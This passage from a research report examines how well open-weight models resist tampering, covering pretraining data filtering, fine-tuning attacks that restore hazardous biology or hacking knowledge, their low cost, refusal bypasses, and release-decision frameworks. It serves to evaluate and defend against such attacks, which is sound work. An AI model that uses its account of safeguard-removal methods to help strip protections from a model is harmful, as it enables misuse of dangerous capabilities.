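3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem dangerous.

The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used the classifier in the last part of training to let some of the rejected documents back in.

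The usual WMDP questions were too easy to game, since always picking the longest answer got 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

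They found no loss of general ability on exam questions outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. This is encouraging, but standard tests may miss some effects of removing so many documents. The models were also fairly weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50 per cent on WMDP, and didn't turn any of them into chat assistants.

The fine-tuning attacks lasted up to 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models pretrained on filtered data resisted attacks of this length, which is more than ten times what models with circuit breakers or other safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

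Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text gave the clearest evidence that models with circuit breakers keep their hazardous knowledge. It quickly undid the circuit breakers but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. Both kinds of model were fine-tuned on the same text, which contained little about biological threats, so the models with circuit breakers must have been recovering something they already knew. Most unlearning studies lack a control like the filtered models.

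Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but less so for a long procedure that the reader needs help to follow.

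Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn precise facts but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this did not convincingly improve on filtering alone.

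### The price of putting it back

O'Brien and colleagues say that ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50. The original four attacks took 17 hours on two processors, or about 8.5 processor-hours each, which Maiwald and colleagues round up to 10 and price at $5 an hour.

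This estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think finding it may be the harder part, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect. If they are right, the protection comes largely from the data being scarce, and it would disappear if someone published a good collection.

Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering in protein language models, where the data is public. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and developers often remove viral proteins from the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without these proteins. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other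 proteins.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. Recovery cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed only $47 to $79 of computing. The attack also made a 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, though this loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering weaker still. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, removed the most medical fifth of the training data, and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed before a filtered model could predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered one.

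| Defence, largest model | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

The last row shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This increased the amount of text needed about twentyfold at the largest size, compared with threefold at the smallest, with little loss of general ability. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed are only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data.

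Document filtering failed here after an attack with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood 305 million. The models and subjects differed, but the studies' different definitions of recovery may matter more. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer difficult questions. To find out whether dangerous knowledge has returned, testers should therefore ask the model questions about it as well as measure how well the model predicts text.

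### Why missing information is no guarantee

A developer might hope to avoid attack testing by proving that the dangerous information is gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* explains why such a proof would not be enough. The paper measures information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing is no help in predicting another. The hoped-for guarantee would say that if this quantity is low enough at release, every attack needs at least a certain number of steps. The argument against it has three parts:

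1. Rescaling a model's weights, as in the hitting-time example, changes how fast it learns but not the information it contains. A guarantee based on information alone therefore has to hold for the fastest learner.
2. Complete filtering makes the weights independent of the removed documents, so the mutual information between them is zero. But the remaining data may have prepared the model to learn the subject quickly, as general biology might do for virology.
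3. Unlearning can aim for a stricter condition, in which the model's internal representations reveal nothing about the right answers. Even then, one training step may restore the ability.

A tiny model shows how this can happen. The input x is either −1 or +1, and the right answer is x itself. The model's output is a × x, and at release a = 0, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The model's error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct. So even when the output carries no information about the answer, no guarantee that covers this model can rule out relearning in one step.

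The opposite can also happen. Suppose the output is a × b × x. If the model starts with a = 0 and b = 1, one training step again corrects it. If both weights start at 0, changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero and ordinary training never changes them. Only the first version recovers under this attack, even though neither contains any information about the answer.

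The proof assumes that the safe and dangerous data are independent samples, but real documents on related subjects overlap. It also rules out only a guarantee that holds for every model in a broad class, which takes just one counterexample. Real filtered models may not behave like the tiny model. The researchers describe the result as a limit on certification and accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack.

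Their claim about Deep Ignorance goes further. The models in their rescaling experiment were its filtered and unfiltered ones, which they fine-tuned for 293 steps, in three runs each, on WMDP questions instead of biology papers. These are the average scores on 100 questions kept out of the attack, with and without rescaling:

| Model | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 42.7% |
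| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 54.0% |

The experiment doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the filtered model's resistance was simply an artefact of how its weights were scaled, because they never tried to speed up the unfiltered model. An attacker would use the best scaling for each model, and the unfiltered model might then have kept its lead. The attack also ran for far fewer than the original study's 10,000 steps and used one fixed step size.

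A smaller experiment in the paper shows why relearning tests need a control. The researchers taught a small language model to sort news articles, then made it unlearn two of the categories. It relearned them in an average of 252 steps. A pretrained model that had never done the sorting task needed only 75, so general language skills can explain the fast relearning, although the comparison isn't clean because this control was much worse at the other categories. Without this control, the unlearned model might have seemed to be recovering hidden knowledge, because a randomly initialised model had not learned the two categories after 1,000 steps.

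Even a complete list of the documents filtered out of the training data can't replace an attack test, because it doesn't show how quickly the model would learn the subject if someone trained it on their own copy of those documents.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered its score on the company's hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points instead of about 48, so the cuts prevented roughly a sixth of the gain.

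This was probably a different kind of filtering from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, filtering the later training data would not have removed whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. An attacker would start with a model that is already good at hacking instead of one that knows nothing about it, and O'Brien and colleagues' results for filtered pretraining would not apply.

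No public test seems to have measured whether fine-tuning restores the missing skill. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, November 2026) showed that users can easily get past the model's refusals, but it tested the model's willingness to help rather than its skill.

The version trained without the cuts would be an ideal point of comparison. A tester could fine-tune the released model on hacking material and record how much training it takes to reach 90.5 per cent. Moonshot is best placed to run this test because it owns the comparison version. Outsiders could still attack the published weights and report how far the score rises above 81 per cent.

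### How far these tests searched

None of these studies reports an automated search over attack settings like the 40-trial searches in TAMPERBENCH. The comparison of eight unlearning methods used a few fine-tuning attacks with settings chosen in advance. Those attacks were enough to show that unlearning fails, but a longer search might have changed the result for TAR.

The lack of a search matters more for filtering, because the main finding there is that attacks failed. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks as well as they could, but they based their main result on four runs and say that other attacks would probably bring out more. Glarou and Jaggi came closer to a search by giving the attacker the best step size and training schedule they had found for each model.

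Choosing the step size separately for each model can remove some apparent resistance to relearning. In one experiment in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, shrinking part of a small model to a fiftieth of its original scale increased relearning from one step to about 300. Adjusting the step size to compensate would restore the original fast run exactly, so an optimiser searching a wide enough range could find the right value. In another experiment, rescaling an unlearned model cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, even though the researchers tried three step sizes for each version. The largest worked best both times, so a wider range might have narrowed the gap.

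A full search would vary the amount and type of attack data and the training settings, and would include attacks that combine fine-tuning with information in the prompt. It would measure general ability in every trial and test knowledge with questions whose answers aren't in the attack data. It would reserve a separate set of these questions for testing the best attack.

The unfiltered model and the control each need their own attack search, with the same budget. If the tester tunes the attack on one model and reuses the settings on the others, the difference between them may only reflect which model the settings suited. With separate searches, the tester can plot recovered knowledge against the amount of training for all the models on one graph. As with refusal hardening, comparison with the undefended model shows how much extra work the defence creates for an attacker. The gap between the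 defended model's curve and the control's shows how much knowledge may still be hidden.

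## Using the result in a decision to release a model

An attack search estimates how easily someone could get round a model's safeguards. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights also needs to know what the model could do without those safeguards, and whether people can already get the same help from another model.

### What a poor or a good score implies

A poor score is firm evidence that the safeguard can be defeated, because the tester has made a harmful copy of the model that still works. The developer should plan the release as if the safeguard didn't exist for anyone willing to repeat the attack. But a poor score doesn't show that the release would be dangerous, because a model that has little information about viruses, for example, is of little use to a bioterrorist even after its refusals are removed.

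A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because it covers only the listed attacks at the stated budget. A regulator could expect fewer people to casually remove the safety training from a model with a good score, but would still need to test what the model can do.

The measure that Dombrowski and colleagues use, compliance multiplied by accuracy, shows how a tamper-resistance score can mislead on its own. These invented figures describe three models after the most harmful attack on each:

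| Model | Compliance with dangerous requests | Accuracy on dangerous questions | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open-weight model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| New model P | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| New model Q | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Although Q resists tampering better than P, only releasing Q would give an attacker more than the existing model does. The product probably understates the problem with Q, because an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again.

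The risk also depends on who can carry out the attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A tester can't assess these groups separately, because ordinary users can download a copy of the model that a professional team has altered.

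### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models that people could already use (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

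The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero and the model kept its general ability, which would be about the worst possible result in a test of refusal hardening. They then trained it further in each of the two fields.

The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The trained version did better on these questions than human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

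One of the main comparisons was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. The cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. None of the models completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints.

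Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological help already available but would not substantially increase it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers did not give other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was, but for a release decision, overestimating the added risk is safer than underestimating it. The researchers may also have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss itself, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A later attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

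OpenAI put a large effort into a few training runs and measured dangerous ability directly, whereas an attack search tries many settings with fairly little effort on each. An attack search is better for estimating how hard a safeguard is to remove, and a worst-case study like OpenAI's is better for estimating what an attacker could do with the model afterwards.

It makes sense to consider the worst case first. If the fully trained model adds little to what people can already download, a poor tamper-resistance score needn't stop the release. If it adds a lot, the case for release depends on the safeguards holding, and the results for refusal hardening and unlearning give a developer little reason to expect them to.

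### Comparisons in later releases

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did a similar study for its first open-weight models. It published Inkling's weights in July 2026 but held back Inkling-Small's until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight ones, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

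This seems to have been a less demanding test than OpenAI's, since the post describes training the models to comply but not training them to become more skilled in dangerous fields. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, but the company ran the fine-tuning study itself. The post gives no scores from that study, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was.

Government agencies compared Kimi K3 with other models before Moonshot published its weights. In one set of 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its choice, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. For K3, comparing abilities was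 more informative than counting refusals would have been.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek made such comparisons part of its release policy in December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
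|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's red lines, mitigation, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

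DeepSeek's red lines are outcomes that it considers unacceptable. The company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses.

DeepSeek requires every candidate for open release to be tested without the filters that surround its online service. This is useful, but it doesn't test resistance to tampering, because the refusals trained into the weights remain in place. Neither ChinaTechNews nor TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) mentions fine-tuning to remove them. A model could therefore score low because it refuses, and be placed in a lower tier than its abilities justify.

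Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of relative comparisons, which is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each new model scores 4 points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best model already available, and each developer considers 4 points too small to matter. After five releases, the best available model scores 20 points higher. DeepSeek's lowest tier is exposed to this problem because its reference point rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. A developer also needs an absolute limit, and should apply it even when a rival has already released a similar model.

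### What developers report

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to make these judgements. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation and widely downloaded according to figures from that October. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tampering tests. Six mentioned selecting or filtering training data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing modified copies.

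Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a method without mentioning it. The missing information is still a problem for a regulator, who can't tell whether a developer skipped a tampering test or ran one and disliked the result. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in whatever evaluation they choose.

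### What the November 2026 framework asks for

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint publication of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It treats tests of dangerous ability after hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. Its other recommendations for this stage include:

- audits by people with full access to the weights and internal representations
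- tests against the full range of tampering, including deleting weights, storing them less precisely, merging models and training a new model on the old one's answers
- a comparison with existing tools and closed models
- new tests after any material change in the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release.

The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green allows full release, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and the modified versions likely to follow. Yellow calls for a restricted or staged release, and red for suspending the release.

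For the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages lets a developer find problems while it can still withdraw the model. Because it can't withdraw the weights once they are published, the evidence from the earlier stages has to be good enough to justify publishing them.

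The framework covers the right kinds of evidence but leaves the threshold to an overall judgement, so two developers could follow it and reach different decisions about similar models. An untried attack may extract more than simulated tampering did, so the framework overstates the case when it describes such tampering as giving tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract. Tse and colleagues recommend reporting wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for closed ones, and a developer should follow that advice even after a thorough search.

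### Whether to publish the test tools

A program that finds the best way to break a safeguard is useful to testers and to anyone who wants to remove the safeguard.

The main argument for publishing such programs is that others can then check a claim. Qi and colleagues could retest TAR and RepNoise because the developers had published their models and code, and the retest exposed errors that nobody could have found from the original papers alone. Casper and colleagues describe current tampering tests as a patchwork that is hard to compare and trust. They add that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing. Publishing the programs would at least save independent testers from having to rebuild every test from a written description.

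The argument against is that a tool that chooses the settings would help people who want to remove a model's safeguards but lack the skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack either the skill or the incentive. The harm might also spread beyond the tested model, since the same report warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

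How much a tool helps attackers depends on what they already have. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for FAR.AI, Casper put the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000. If such copies of a model already exist, a tool that repeats known attacks on it saves an attacker very little effort. The case for withholding a tool is much stronger if it defeats a defence that had withstood earlier attacks, or restores knowledge that the developer had filtered out, because attackers can't already download such a model.

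Testers can publish the scoring program, the judge's instructions, and the harm and capability scores for every trial, which is enough for readers to check most of the analysis. The winning settings and the attack data are more useful to an attacker, so testers can share them only with vetted researchers. Everyone else then has to rely on those researchers to confirm that the attack works as described.

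As precautions, Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. Most of their biology tests used harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones, and they ran their cybersecurity exercises in contained environments. Testers can also withhold the model's harmful answers, since readers need the scores and the judge's error rate more than the text. An attack search produces a modified model in every trial, so the tester should restrict access to any copies needed for re-scoring and delete the rest.

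Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, might one day make private results easier to check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that a developer could use one to prove that a particular model got a given result on a given test, without revealing the model's weights. The proof would not show whether the tester had looked hard for a better attack.

### What a published claim should state

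Readers can't judge how hard a tester looked unless the report describes the search. Thinking Machines' post names the type of tampering and the outside testers, but not the computing budget, any limit on capability loss or the number of repeated runs. A published claim of tamper resistance should state:

- the kinds of tampering tested, and the important ones left out
- the search budget, including the trials and computing for each attack and the number of trials that met the cap
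- the capability cap, whether the tester fixed it in advance, and the results at a lower and a higher cap
- the measures of harm and ability, the judge, and the scores of the undefended model, the released model and the worst tampered copy
- the number of seeds and how much the results varied between them
- who ran the test, who paid for it and what access they had to the model.
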